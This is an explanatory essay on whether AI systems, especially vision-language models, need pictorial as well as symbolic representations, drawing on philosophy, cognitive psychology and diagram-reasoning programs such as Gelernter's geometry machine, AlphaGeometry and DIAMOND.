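# Whether AI systems need pictorial representations as well as symbolic ones

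## What pictorial and symbolic representations are, and how a model takes in an image

A representation stands for something else, as a map stands for a town. The same thing can be represented pictorially, in a way that works like a picture, or symbolically, in a way that works like a sentence. From the 1970s onwards, psychologists and philosophers argued about which kind of representation people use when they visualise a scene. A similar question now arises about whether AI systems that take in photographs and diagrams need pictorial representations or whether symbolic ones would be enough.

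Suppose one person draws a three-by-three grid with a cup in the top-left cell and a plate in the centre, and another writes "the cup is above and to the left of the plate". Both show where the cup is relative to the plate, so they share some content (what a representation is about), but they differ in format (how it carries that information). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* illustrates the distinction with a red apple on a green table, which a picture and a sentence can both represent. Many parts of the picture represent parts of the scene, but very few parts of the sentence do.

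In the cup example, the grid gives more information than the sentence. It shows that the cup's cell and the plate's cell touch at a corner and that the other seven cells are empty, while the sentence would also be true of a cup three metres from its plate. A description with the same information as the grid would be something like "cup in row 1, column 1; plate in row 2, column 2; nothing elsewhere". If a system does better with the grid than with the short sentence, the extra information, rather than the format, may be the whole reason.

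In a pictorial representation, the parts stand for parts of the thing shown, and the layout preserves the spatial relations among them. Philosophers often say "iconic" or "depictive" instead of "pictorial". The condition that parts stand for parts is called the parts principle. Maley illustrates it in *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts* with a map, where a piece of the map represents a piece of the terrain. Likewise, if you cut off the left-hand column of the grid, it is still a picture of the left-hand side of the scene.

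A symbolic (or propositional) representation consists of separate symbols combined by rules, and its meaning does not depend on resemblance or layout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes such a system as one that builds complex symbols from simple ones, so that the meaning of the whole depends systematically on the meanings of its parts. English sentences are the familiar example, but a formula such as ABOVE-LEFT(cup, plate) is also symbolic. Swapping "cup" and "plate" reverses the stated positions, even though both words stay on the same line of the page.

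These are working definitions. Quilty-Dunn, in *Visual Icons*, finds little agreement on what makes a representation iconic and collects five properties that different writers have proposed as the distinguishing feature. The choice of criterion affects borderline cases such as a mercury thermometer, in which the height of the liquid stands for a temperature. The thermometer counts as iconic under one popular formula, the representation "of magnitudes, by magnitudes", but fails the stricter test because its layout doesn't mirror the layout of anything.

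### Pictures, continuous values and images

Whether a representation is pictorial does not depend on whether its values are continuous (varying without steps) or discrete (drawn from a finite set). A bitmap, the ordinary way of storing a digital image, has a finite number of pixels, each with one of a finite number of colours, so it is entirely discrete. It is still pictorial because the pixels in its top-left corner represent the top-left corner of the scene.

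The confusion has a history in the study of analog representation, a wider family that includes photographs and thermometers. *Analog Computation and Representation* (Maley, 2020) argues that the received view that analog computation is essentially about continuity is wrong, because engineers built analog computers that worked in discrete steps. Maley's later paper on icons gives the example of a watch's second hand that ticks once a second. The hand has only sixty positions, each corresponding to a range of moments, but it is still analog because its position advances as time advances and so preserves the order of the moments. A digital thermometer's display is not analog, because the digits "34" need not be bigger than the digits "33", whereas a column of mercury is taller at 34 °C than at 33 °C.

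A representation can also have continuous values without being a picture. A language model converts each word or word fragment in its vocabulary into a long list of continuous numbers. The list for "cup" encodes that vocabulary entry without depicting a cup.

Whether a representation is pictorial or symbolic depends on its form, not its subject. The sentence "The photograph is blurred" is symbolic even though it describes an image. Similarly, a program might take in a photograph and store only a list of the objects in it, which is symbolic information about an image.

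### The path of an image through a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. The introductory textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such models into a vision encoder that turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a language model, and a mechanism that joins the two.

Take the cup and plate again, as a colour image 48 pixels wide and 48 high, so that each cell of the grid is a square of 16 by 16 pixels. To the computer this is an array of 48 × 48 × 3 numbers, with one value each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A vision transformer, a very common kind of encoder, begins by cutting the image into non-overlapping squares known as patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, it gets nine, one for each cell. (Real inputs are larger. An image 224 pixels on a side gives 196 patches of this size.) The encoder writes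 out the pixel values of each patch as a single list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers and computes a vector from it:

*z*ⱼ = *W* *x*ⱼ + *b* + *p*ⱼ

Here *x*ⱼ is the list of pixel values for patch *j*, *W* and *b* are a matrix and a vector learned in training, and *p*ⱼ is a position code, a vector that varies with the patch's place in the image. The nine resulting vectors then go through a stack of layers that use self-attention, an operation that updates each vector with a weighted mixture of information from all of them. The output is again nine vectors, each reflecting its own patch and its surroundings.

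The language model cannot use these vectors directly because it works in its own vector space, often with a different number of dimensions. A projection layer, which is a small trained network or sometimes a single matrix, converts them. Many models then put the converted vectors in the same sequence as the text. The question "Where is the cup?" becomes a few text tokens, which are also vectors, and these join the nine visual tokens. The language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the visual tokens and the text so far. Some designs instead keep the text and visual vectors separate and add layers that let the text vectors draw on the visual ones, which Vo describes as cross-attention.

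Up to this point the design preserves the layout of the scene fairly well. There is one token per square, and the position code marks which square it came from. The code is needed because self-attention by itself does not take order into account. Without it, swapping the cup and the plate would give the encoder the same nine vectors in a different order, and no later step that ignored the order could tell the two scenes apart. Even with a position code, a patch vector can be described either as a piece of a picture in its proper place or as an entry in a list, "cup, row 1, column 1". Inside a patch, it is even less clear which description fits. If the handle of the cup points left, that information is somewhere in the mixture that *W* has made of 768 pixel values, and no part of the vector need correspond to the handle.

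The layout could also disappear if an encoder pools its output, which means averaging the vectors from all locations into one. The average of nine vectors is the same whatever their order, so the arrangement of one part per region is lost. Some of the information may survive, because each vector already included its position code and information about its surroundings, and the average might still indicate a cup at the upper left. Vo notes that a single pooled vector may be enough for coarse classification or for finding images that match a caption, but that developers usually prefer one token per location for detailed questions. BLIP-2, an influential design, compresses the encoder's output into a small set of tokens that need not correspond to squares of the image. The layout could also disappear in later layers, because every layer mixes information across tokens and the fifth vector need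 not continue to represent the centre of the image.

A unified multimodal model can produce images as well as take them in. It generates visual tokens, which may be continuous vectors or entries from a finite codebook, and a decoder turns the tokens into pixels.

### Why a vector is not obviously in either format

The numbers inside a network at a given moment, its activations, do not look like pictures or sentences, but their appearance tells us little about what kind of representation they are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* imagines a box with a crude image of a rabbit on its surface. The image might come from a slide projector inside the box or from a computer using strings of 0s and 1s, and the entry counts only the projector as pictorial. This seems to conflict with treating a bitmap as pictorial, since a bitmap is also a string of 0s and 1s. The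 entry eases this difficulty by reporting the philosopher Ned Block's point that what kind of representation something is depends largely on the system in which it functions.

For example, the grid with the cup and plate can be stored as a list, row by row, with 1 for the cup, 2 for the plate and 0 for an empty cell: 1 0 0 0 2 0 0 0 0. One program finds what lies directly below a cell by moving three places along the list. It treats the list as a grid, since its operations depend on which cells are neighbours. Another program looks up the whole string in a table, where the entry 100020000 leads to the words "cup above and left of plate". This program treats the string as a single symbol, and any other string would have served as well. The numbers are identical in both cases, and only the programs' use of them differs. *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum* (2023) makes a similar theoretical argument,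 that the difference between iconic and symbolic representation lies in the rules that connect signs with their contents and not in the signs themselves.

The activations in a real network can encode a grid without looking like one. Multiplying the list of nine numbers by an invertible 9 × 9 matrix can make every number in the result a blend of all nine cells. No single entry then stands for the top-left cell, but multiplying by the inverse matrix recovers the original list, and networks multiply by matrices at every layer. The blended vector also still changes in a regular way when the cup moves. Machine-learning researchers call this property equivariance, and *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields speak of representation, identifies it with what philosophers call iconic format.

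We therefore can't infer the format of a model's representations from the fact that it is a neural network. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* recalls a 1980s argument that thought requires a language-like format, that neural networks mostly lack one, and that they therefore cannot be a good theory of the mind. The paper sides with the reply that other formats might support the same abilities. It points to later work in which networks approximate the combining of parts into wholes through many soft constraints, a structure with no clear counterpart among pictures or sentences on paper. It also warns against concluding that a model's activations are pictorial because they are not symbolic, or the reverse.

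We can't tell whether a model's internal representations are symbolic or pictorial just from knowing that it learned from text. A network that predicts the next word in a set of walking directions might do so by stringing phrases together or by tracking locations in a map-like arrangement, and it would output text either way. Similarly, a network that takes in photographs could reduce them to something like labels in its first few layers.

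Researchers look inside models with two main tools. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. Researchers might show the model thousands of grids, record the activations and train the probe to identify the cell that holds the cup. If it succeeds on new grids, the activations contain the cup's position in a form that this kind of classifier can extract. The result depends on the classifier. As Baker and colleagues point out, the output of the retina contains the information needed to identify an object, but a simple decoder cannot extract it. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found.

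A causal intervention tests whether the model uses a representation. The experimenter changes or replaces some activations and checks whether the output changes. For example, one could insert the activations recorded when the cup was at the bottom right while the model is processing the original picture. If the answer switches to "below and to the right of the plate", those activations affect the answer. Even this result may not reveal the representation's format. Baker and colleagues cite the frog's optic tectum, a brain region that responds to small moving dark spots. Biologists have known for decades that it controls the frog's snapping at prey, but they still debate the format of the representation. An intervention provides evidence about format only if it shows how the activations affect the output, for instance that altering the part for one region of the image changes only the answers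 about that region.

### Three senses of "need"

People who say that AI systems need pictorial representations can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

People who say an AI system needs pictorial representations may mean that some task is impossible without them. For example, they might claim that no program working only on symbols could decide whether one jigsaw piece fits another, however long it ran. This is hard to defend for digital images, because a long enough list of statements about individual pixels contains the same information as the image. The claim therefore needs a restriction, perhaps on the program's memory or on the operations available to it.

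A weaker claim is that the task is easier with a pictorial format. If ten objects are placed on a grid, their positions fix the spatial relations between all 45 pairs, and a program can find any of these relations by comparing two cells. If the program has only sentences that relate each object to the one before, it must combine several to compare the first object with the last, and sometimes the sentences don't determine the answer. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani call such explanations efficiency-based. These explanations depend heavily on which alternative the pictorial format is compared with. A table of coordinates is symbolic, and it would do about as well as the grid for this task.

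Finally, the claim may be that nobody can correctly explain a particular model without mentioning a pictorial format. This claim is about how the model works, including how it can manipulate its internal states, and it can be true even if other methods would have worked equally well. Suppose two systems answer every question about the cup and the plate correctly, one using a grid and the other a list of sentences. If a small part of each is erased, the first loses everything about one region of the scene, while the second loses one fact, which may concern objects at opposite ends of the scene. An engineer who thought the first system used a list of sentences would have predicted all its correct answers but been wrong about how it fails when damaged.

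## Arguments from theory for and against a separate format

In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed a program that would decide what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a strategy would achieve its goal. The philosopher Aaron Sloman objected in *Interactions Between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence* (1971) that people also reason with maps, diagrams and models, and that an intelligent robot might have to do the same.

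### Analogical and Fregean representations

Sloman called maps, pictures and scale models analogical. In an analogical representation, parts stand for parts of the thing represented, and the properties and relations of those parts stand for properties and relations in the thing. He called logical formulas and most sentences Fregean, after the logician Gottlob Frege, who analysed them as functions applied to arguments. To work out who "the brother of the wife of Tom" is, you start with Tom, find his wife, and then find her brother. The structure of the phrase matches this procedure, not the structure of the man it refers to.

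This is close to the distinction between pictorial and symbolic, but "analogical" covers more than "pictorial". A list of names in order of height is analogical because the order of the names stands for the order of the heights, though the list is not a picture. Some representations are partly analogical and partly symbolic. Sloman's *Afterthoughts on Analogical Representations* gives the pair "She shot him and kissed him" and "She kissed him and shot him", which differ in meaning because the order of the verbs stands for the order of the events.

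Many philosophers of the time thought that diagrams could at best help people find a proof, and that the proof itself had to be in logic. Sloman replied that an inference can be valid without sentences. For example, let circle A stand for the men in a room, B for the students and C for people with red hair. Drawing A inside B shows that all the men are students, and drawing B apart from C shows that none of the students has red hair. A is then also apart from C, which shows that none of the men has red hair. This inference is valid in the logicians' sense because no arrangement of people in the room could make the first two relations correct and the third wrong.

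He also argued that analogical representations make some searches easier. Suppose a dog wants food on the far side of a fence. You can draw a straight line on a map from the dog to the food and bend it until it clears the end of the fence. A small change to the line makes a small change to the route, and nearly every line you could draw is a route of some kind. But replacing one word in a description may give you a completely different route, or a phrase that describes nothing, like "the largest prime number".

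A map is also easier to update than a list of statements. For 20 towns, a list that describes the relative position of every pair has 190 statements, and each town appears in 19 of them. To correct the position of one town, you would have to revise 19 statements but move only one dot on the map.

Sloman concluded that a robot might need analogical representations to cope efficiently with space, which is the second sense of "need". He also granted that Fregean languages are more general, since the same rules work for politics, music and chemistry, and it is hard to imagine one kind of map that could represent all three.

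In 1975 Sloman withdrew part of the argument. He still thought the distinction was real, but admitted he had written as though anyone who used logic would store their statements in no particular order, which competent programmers don't do. For example, a program could store the statements "Ann is taller than Bob", "Bob is taller than Cath" and "Cath is taller than Dan", each with pointers to the others that mention the same people. It could then follow the pointers from Ann to Dan as it would read down a list in order of height. Similarly, a program could store an image as statements that each give the value at one pair of coordinates, and use them as a grid if it had a good index for finding statements about neighbouring points. Sloman concluded that suitably organised Fregean representations could supply all the benefits of analogical ones, but not that analogical representations were unnecessary,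 because the indexed statements would themselves function as an analogical representation.

He also gave an example in which simulation is the wrong method. If you start in room A and walk back and forth between rooms A and B, where are you after 377 moves? You could simulate every move, but it is quicker to notice that an odd number of moves always ends in room B.

Several confusions in this debate arise because one format can be built out of another. Sloman (1995), in *Musings on the roles of logical and non-logical representations in intelligence*, warns about arguments that overlook how a system may use different formats at different levels. A route planner might move a point across a grid, the grid might consist of indexed statements, and the statements might consist of bits in memory. Whether the planner uses a picture depends on the level you ask about. Waskan, in *Applications of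 an Implementation Story for Non-sentential Models*, similarly proposes that neurons carry out computations, which in turn realise models in the human mind that are not sentence-like. "Computers only process symbols" is therefore a poor argument against pictorial representations in AI.

### Counting the steps

Sloman had described the efficiency of maps in general terms, and the psychologists Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon worked out how to measure it. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987), they call two representations informationally equivalent if each could be constructed from the information in the other. Informationally equivalent representations are also computationally equivalent if any inference that is quick and easy with one is quick and easy with the other. Computational equivalence depends on the program as well as the data, because the program determines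 which operations are quick.

Suppose 100 different objects are arranged in a grid of ten rows and ten columns, with a cup somewhere in the middle. A list of sentences could give the same information, such as "the cup is immediately left of the bowl" and "the jug is immediately above the cup". Each row and each column has nine such pairs, which makes 180 sentences. The grid and the list are informationally equivalent because you could reconstruct either one from the other.

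Reading a cell, reading a sentence and looking something up in an index each count as one step. A program that already knows which cell the cup is in can find the object to its right in one step. If the sentences are in random order, a program with the list has to read them until it finds the right one, which takes 90.5 steps on average.

| Question | Grid, starting at the cup | Unordered list | List with an index of names |
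|---|---|---|---|
| What is to the right of the cup? | 1 | 90.5 on average, 180 at worst | at most 5 |
| What are all the cup's neighbours? | 4 | about 145 on average, 180 at worst | at most 5 |
| What are the next five objects to the right? | 5 | about 453 on average | at most 25 |

For the second question, a program with the unordered list can stop once it has found four neighbours, since no object has more, but on average it reads about 145 sentences to find the fourth. The last column is for the same list with an index from each name to the sentences, at most four, that contain it. The index removes nearly all of the grid's advantage, as Sloman had said it would.

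The comparison overstates the grid's advantage a little, because a program using the grid may have to find the cup first. If the program has no index and checks the cells one by one, this takes 50.5 steps on average, which makes the grid less than twice as fast as the list for a single question. The grid's advantage grows when each answer provides the starting point for the next question.

Larkin and Simon's main example is a mechanics problem with three pulleys, several ropes and two weights, in which the task is to find the ratio of the weights when the system balances. The solution takes seven inferences, each using a value from an earlier one, and shows that the second weight is five times the first. When the problem was given as a list, their program had to consider 138 elements. The first inference alone took 25, because one of the rules applies only if a weight hangs from a single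 rope, and the program had to search the whole list to check that no other rope held it. When the problem included locations, the program moved from each weight, rope or pulley to something adjacent, with at most two places to try next. Its few false starts failed immediately.

What Larkin and Simon call a diagram in this experiment is a set of formal expressions with a letter for each location, such as "hangs *a* from *b*", and the program can retrieve everything at a given location at once. The comparison is therefore evidence for indexing information by place, which a drawing on paper does, but a well-organised set of symbols would do too. Larkin and Simon also say explicitly that they are analysing representations on paper, not those in the head.

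### Conclusions that a drawing gives for free

A diagram can also save work by showing things that its author never stated. Larkin and Simon's second example is a geometry problem about two parallel lines and two other lines that cross them and each other. No angles or triangles appear in the premises, but the solver has to prove that two triangles are congruent. Once you draw the four lines, you can see the triangles, their angles, and which angles correspond. A program that works from the sentences has to derive each triangle, angle, and correspondence before it can apply a theorem to it.

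A diagram helps only someone who knows what to look for. An experienced chess player sees at a glance that a column of the board is open, while a beginner sees some empty squares. Larkin and Simon suggest that physics students who refuse to draw diagrams may simply lack the rules for drawing inferences from them. They also point out that every diagram makes some inferences easy, but these may not be the ones the problem requires, so even an expert may not find a diagram useful.

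Drawing some relationships in a diagram forces you to draw others, which makes diagrams useful but can also make them misleading. If you draw circle A inside circle B, and B apart from circle C, you can't avoid drawing A apart from C. That conclusion is correct, but sometimes the geometry of the page forces you to draw something that does not follow from the premises.

Consider four committees and four people, each of whom sits on every committee except one:

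- Committee 1: Ben, Carla and Dev
- Committee 2: Ann, Carla and Dev
- Committee 3: Ann, Ben and Dev
- Committee 4: Ann, Ben and Carla

Any three of the four committees share a member, the person missing from the fourth, but nobody sits on all four. Suppose we want to draw each committee as a convex region on the page, with regions overlapping exactly where committees share members. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as is true of circles, ovals and rectangles.

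The drawing is impossible. Helly's theorem, a result in geometry from the early twentieth century, states that if every three of a finite collection of convex regions in a plane share a point, then all of them share a point. For four regions the proof is short. Mark a point for each person inside the three regions for their committees. There are two cases:

1. One point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. Say it is Dev's. Ann, Ben and Carla all sit on committee 4, so region 4 contains their three points and, because it is convex, the whole triangle. Dev's point is therefore in region 4, and it was already in regions 1, 2 and 3.
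2. No point lies inside the triangle formed by the others. The points are then the corners of a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross. Say that one diagonal joins Ann to Ben and the other joins Carla to Dev. Ann and Ben both sit on committees 3 and 4, so their diagonal lies in both of those regions. Carla and Dev both sit on committees 1 and 2, so their diagonal lies in those. The crossing point is in all four.

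The other choices of people work the same way. Anyone who draws the committees like this will get a region common to all four and may wrongly conclude that somebody sits on all of them. The written lists don't cause this problem.

The result applies only to diagrams with convex regions. You could draw the committees correctly with bent or horseshoe-shaped regions, or shade the central region to show that it is empty, though the shading would then be a symbol whose meaning depends on a convention. Convex regions in three dimensions would also work, since any three faces of a triangular pyramid meet at a corner but no point lies on all four. With five committees, the same difficulty arises in three dimensions. A system that could reason only with convex regions would therefore be unable to represent some ordinary facts, and would need, in the strictest sense, something more than its pictures.

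### Anderson's argument that behaviour can't reveal the format

Larkin and Simon chose the formats of the representations they compared, but nobody knows in advance what format people or most trained networks use. In the 1970s debate about mental imagery, many imagery researchers favoured picture-like representations, while critics such as Zenon Pylyshyn favoured propositions. Anderson (1978) argued that no behavioural experiment could settle the question, because a change of format can always be offset by a change in the processes that use it.

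The argument starts with a system that responds to a stimulus *S* in three stages. A process *E* encodes the stimulus as an internal state, a process *T* transforms that state (for example, by rotating it), and a process *D* turns the result into the response, *D*(*T*(*E*(*S*))).

Now take a second format and a conversion *m* that pairs each state in the first format with a different state in the second. Nothing is lost in the conversion, so its inverse *m*⁻¹ recovers the original. Give the second system these processes:

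- *E*\* encodes the stimulus as *E* would and then applies *m*.
- *T*\* applies *m*⁻¹, then *T*, then *m*.
- *D*\* applies *m*⁻¹ and then *D*.

When the second system runs through its three stages, each *m* is followed by an *m*⁻¹ that cancels it, leaving *D*(*T*(*E*(*S*))). The two systems therefore give the same response to every stimulus. To make them also equally fast, Anderson assumes the second system can do the conversions and the transformation together in the time the first takes for the transformation alone.

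Anderson uses an example to show that converting everything back and forth, which may seem like cheating, is often unnecessary. In a well-known experiment, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. An imagery model might store the letter as a grid of 1s and 0s and rotate the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. A propositional model might store statements about the letter's lines, their lengths, and their angles to a reference direction. According to the recipe, this model should convert its statements into a grid, rotate the grid, and convert it back into statements. But rotation changes only the angles, so the model can change them directly by a small amount at each step. Anderson thought that changing angles in small, slow steps was no more arbitrary than rotating a grid that way.

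Hayes-Roth (1978) replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. He rejected, among other things, the assumption that an invertible function links the states of rival theories. For example, the sentence "the cup is to the left of the plate" is true of many different pictures, so converting between the sentence and any one picture adds or loses information. A system that stores only the sentence will do worse than one that stores a picture when asked how far apart the objects are. Anderson could respond that the propositional system might store the distance as well. If so, experiments can still rule out particular combinations of format, content and process, but not a format on its own.

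Another reply is to look for evidence about the processing between stimulus and response. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* discusses how to choose between programs that produce the same behaviour, and reports Pylyshyn's view that the main evidence is relative complexity, which is roughly how much more work one input takes than another. For example, a program that multiplies by repeated addition takes longer when the multiplier is larger, while one that looks up the answer in a table may not. Such differences in timing are useful evidence if the speeds of the basic operations are known. They fail to rule out Anderson's second system only because he is free to choose how fast its operations are.

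Anderson allowed some exceptions. He thought considerations of simplicity and efficiency might show whether people have one code for both words and images or a separate code for each. He also restricted his conclusion to cases without "decisive physiological data", and accepted that opening the brain and watching it operate on pictures or propositions would settle the question. But he doubted neuroscientists would ever get such direct evidence.

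Researchers can record every activation in an artificial neural network, rerun the same input, and change any value. They also know how much computation is available. If a network has 24 layers, a process that converts a state, transforms it and converts it back has to fit into those layers, and researchers can look for the conversions. They no longer have to assume how fast the operations are.

Even then, the problem remains if *m* is multiplication by an invertible matrix, because the next layer can include *m*⁻¹ in its own weights, leaving no separate conversion to find. One researcher could describe the activations as a grid and another as a blend of all the grid's cells, and both would predict the same outputs. Anderson thought that when the operations of two systems correspond this closely, the distinction between them is almost meaningless.

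This may go too far, because the two versions respond differently to damage. Setting one number to zero erases one cell of a plain grid but may disturb every cell of a blended one. How much of the state the next stage reads can also matter. Baker and colleagues note that connections between neurons are typically sparse, so a brain may not be able to use a blended version of a state as easily as the original. A layer that reads every number can use both equally easily. The format therefore depends on which operations the rest of the network can perform easily, even when every activation has been recorded.

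### Equivariance

One way to make the idea of format precise enough to test in a network is equivariance, the property that transforming the input transforms the internal representation in a corresponding way. As an equation, it is

*f*(*g*·*x*) = *ρ*(*g*) *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is an image, *f* is the part of the network that turns it into an internal state, and *g* is a transformation, such as shifting the image one cell to the right. The shifted image is *g*·*x*, and *ρ*(*g*) is the operation on internal states that corresponds to *g*. The equation means that shifting the image and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying *ρ*(*g*). The same *ρ*(*g*) has to work for every image.

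The three-by-three grid with the cup (1) in the top-left cell and the plate (2) in the centre is stored row by row as 1 0 0 0 2 0 0 0 0. Shifting everything one cell to the right gives 0 1 0 0 0 2 0 0 0. Here *ρ*(*g*) moves every number one place along its row, and it does the same for any other arrangement of objects that leaves the right-hand column free.

An equivariant state preserves relations that hold in the world, which is why Baker and colleagues equate equivariance with iconic format. However, equivariance is not enough to make a state a picture on a strict definition. Suppose the network stores only the coordinates of the cup and then the plate, row before column, as the list (1, 1, 2, 2). After the shift, the list is (1, 2, 2, 3). Here *ρ*(*g*) adds 1 to each column number, whatever the starting positions. The list is also equivariant under rotation. A quarter-turn clockwise moves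 an object from row *r* and column *c* to row *c* and column 4 − *r*, so the original list becomes (1, 3, 2, 2), with the cup at the top right and the plate still in the centre.

The four coordinates represent relations among places and change as predictably as the grid does. They aren't a picture, though, because none of the numbers stands for a region of the scene. Cutting the list in two wouldn't give you the left and right halves of the table.

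The equation is also too easy to satisfy if *ρ*(*g*) can be any operation. If an encoder gives every image a different state, you can define *ρ*(*g*) as "recover the image, transform it, and encode it again". This is Anderson's *T*\*, and it makes his propositional system equivariant by construction. Researchers who want equivariance to count as evidence therefore have to restrict *ρ*(*g*), for example to multiplication by a single matrix, which probes for rotation can test. A list of coordinates can also pass this test if it includes a constant 1, because a single matrix can then shift or rotate the coordinates.

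A test for a pictorial format has to check whether the internal state divides into parts that each represent one region of the image, and whether the contents of each part move to the part for the neighbouring region when the image shifts. A grid passes this test, but a list of coordinates doesn't. If a matrix has mixed the grid's values together, the grid passes only after someone finds the matrix that reverses the mixing, so failing to find such parts wouldn't prove that they are absent.

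### Whether human perception is iconic

Philosophers still disagree about whether human perception uses a different kind of representation from thought. Ned Block, in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), holds that perception is iconic and does not involve concepts or propositions, whereas thought typically involves both. By "iconic" he means roughly that differences between perceptual states mirror differences between the things perceived, so that similar shades of colour, for example, produce similar states. This is closer to equivariance than to the requirement that parts of a representation stand for parts of what it represents. One of his arguments is that infants perceive colours in categories well before there is good evidence that they can use colour concepts in thought. Perceiving things in categories is therefore not enough to show that perception uses concepts.

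Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town* (2023), argue that some perceptual representations already have a language-like structure. Much of their evidence comes from work on object files, temporary records of an object's features that follow the object as it moves. In a typical experiment, a letter appears briefly in a box, the box moves, and a second letter appears. People name the second letter faster if it matches the one they saw earlier in the same box. Experimenters have found a similar advantage when the first item is a word and the second is a picture of the thing it names, which would be surprising if the record were just an image. People can also forget an object's colour but remember its orientation, as one would expect if they stored the two separately. The three philosophers do not deny that perception also uses iconic representations.

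Block replies that these tasks depend on working memory, so they may measure what happens to a perception after the mind has started to use it for thinking. The disagreement is therefore partly about where perception stops, and more experiments on object files seem unlikely to resolve it unless both sides first agree on that.

If Block is right about people, a vision-language model organised like a human mind would have pictorial states in its vision encoder, symbolic states somewhere in its language model, and a conversion in between. A model with separate records of objects and their features deep inside its encoder would then differ from us in that respect. If Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum are right, a model organised like a human mind would have both formats in its encoder, so such records would make the model more like us.

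Neither view implies that a model must be organised like a human mind to do well. The number of steps a task takes depends on the model's own operations. Even if human vision turned out to be entirely iconic, an encoder that passed on only accurate coordinates might answer every question about where the cup is. But it would fail on a question about the shape of the handle unless it had also stored that shape.

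## Programs built to store and manipulate picture-like structures

Programmers have given computers diagrams to reason with since the late 1950s. A working program of this kind shows that a picture-like structure is good enough for the task, but not that the task requires one, because another program might do it with symbols alone. These programs are still useful evidence, because their designers had to specify what the picture was for and what they left to symbols.

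### Diagrams in geometry provers

Herbert Gelernter and his colleagues built a geometry machine at IBM in the late 1950s that proved theorems from school geometry by working backwards. It looked for statements that would imply the theorem, then for statements that would imply those, until it reached the premises. Many of these statements were false, and trying to prove them could waste a lot of time. Gelernter therefore supplied a diagram with each problem, as a list of coordinates for the points, and the machine discarded any statement that was false in the diagram.

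To prove that sides AB and CD of a parallelogram ABCD are the same length, a program can look for two congruent triangles in which AB and CD are corresponding sides. The diagonal AC gives two triangles, ABC and CDA, which can be matched in two ways. If A corresponds to C and B to D, then BC must equal DA. If A corresponds to D and B to C, then BC must equal CA. In a diagram with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (5, 3) and (1, 3), BC and DA are both about 3.2 and CA is about 5.8, so the program can drop the second match without trying to prove it.

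A coincidence in the diagram, such as BC and CA happening to be equal, did little harm. The program would waste time on the false match, but it would still have to find a formal proof. The machine also took some facts directly from the diagram, such as which points were on opposite sides of a line. It listed these in the proof as assumptions, which were only as reliable as the drawing.

The goals, rules and finished proof in Gelernter's machine were all symbolic, and the diagram was too, strictly speaking, since it was a list of coordinates. Reiter (1972), in *The Use of Models in Automatic Theorem-Proving*, took the machine as a prototype and generalised it to arbitrary models, meaning any particular case in which the premises are true. For example, a program proving something about all even numbers could test its subgoals on the number 6. This suggests that Gelernter's machine benefited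 from having an example to check, whether or not the example was a picture.

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, reasons in a formal language. A symbolic engine derives everything it can from the premises. If it doesn't reach the goal, a language model proposes an extra point or line, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine runs again. The system solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its successor, AlphaGeometry2 (2025), solved 42 of the 50 geometry problems from the olympiads of 2000 to 2024.

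Both systems also compute coordinates for the points. The engine uses these numerical diagrams to check conditions that would be tedious to prove, such as whether two triangles have their corners in the same clockwise order. AlphaGeometry2 also gives its language model a list of facts that hold numerically in the diagram. Systems that most people would call symbolic therefore still use Gelernter's idea of consulting an example.

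AlphaGeometry2's developers also tried adding a real picture. They trained a version of the language model that received an image of the diagram along with the text. On its own, this version solved no more olympiad problems than before, but it proposed slightly different extra points, which helped when they combined it with other models. They suspected that olympiad diagrams are too crowded and that cutting an image into patches loses some spatial information. The experiment tested only one way of supplying a picture to a system that already had the coordinates, and an encoder that handled diagrams better might have done more.

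Olympiad geometry problems no longer require a separate geometry engine. In July 2025 a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, solved the geometry problem at that year's olympiad and wrote the proof in ordinary prose. We can't tell from the proof what format the model used internally.

### Proofs made of cuts in a diagram

In Gelernter's machine the diagram only helped with the search. In DIAMOND, which Mateja Jamnik developed in the late 1990s, operations on a diagram are the steps of the proof. One of its theorems is that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*².

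The user starts with a particular case, such as a four-by-four square of dots. Cutting an L-shaped strip from two adjacent sides removes 7 dots and leaves a three-by-three square. The next strip has 5 dots, the next has 3, and one dot is left, so 16 = 7 + 5 + 3 + 1. The user does the same for a square of another size. DIAMOND then looks for the pattern the examples share and turns it into a general recipe for a square of side *n*, which is to keep cutting strips until nothing remains.

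The recipe might still fail for a size that nobody tried. Jamnik relied on a principle from logic called the constructive ω-rule. Under this rule, if a single procedure generates a proof of a statement for each number *n*, you can conclude that the statement is true for every *n*. Someone still has to show that the procedure does this. Here the argument is by induction. Removing a strip from a square of side *n* + 1 takes away 2*n* + 1 dots, the next odd number, and leaves a square of side *n*.

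The cuts are pictorial, but the recipe and the check on it are symbolic. This division is hard to avoid, because any square you draw has a definite number of dots along its side, so you cannot draw "for every *n*". DIAMOND shows that sequences of diagram operations can be rigorous proofs, but because the user chose the cuts, it does not show that a program can discover such proofs.

### Images generated from descriptions

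Kosslyn and Shwartz (1977), in *A Simulation of Visual Imagery*, instead aimed to model how people form and inspect mental images. Their program generates a surface representation, which is spatial and roughly pictorial, from a deep representation. The deep representation contains information about an object's appearance and facts about the object in propositional form.

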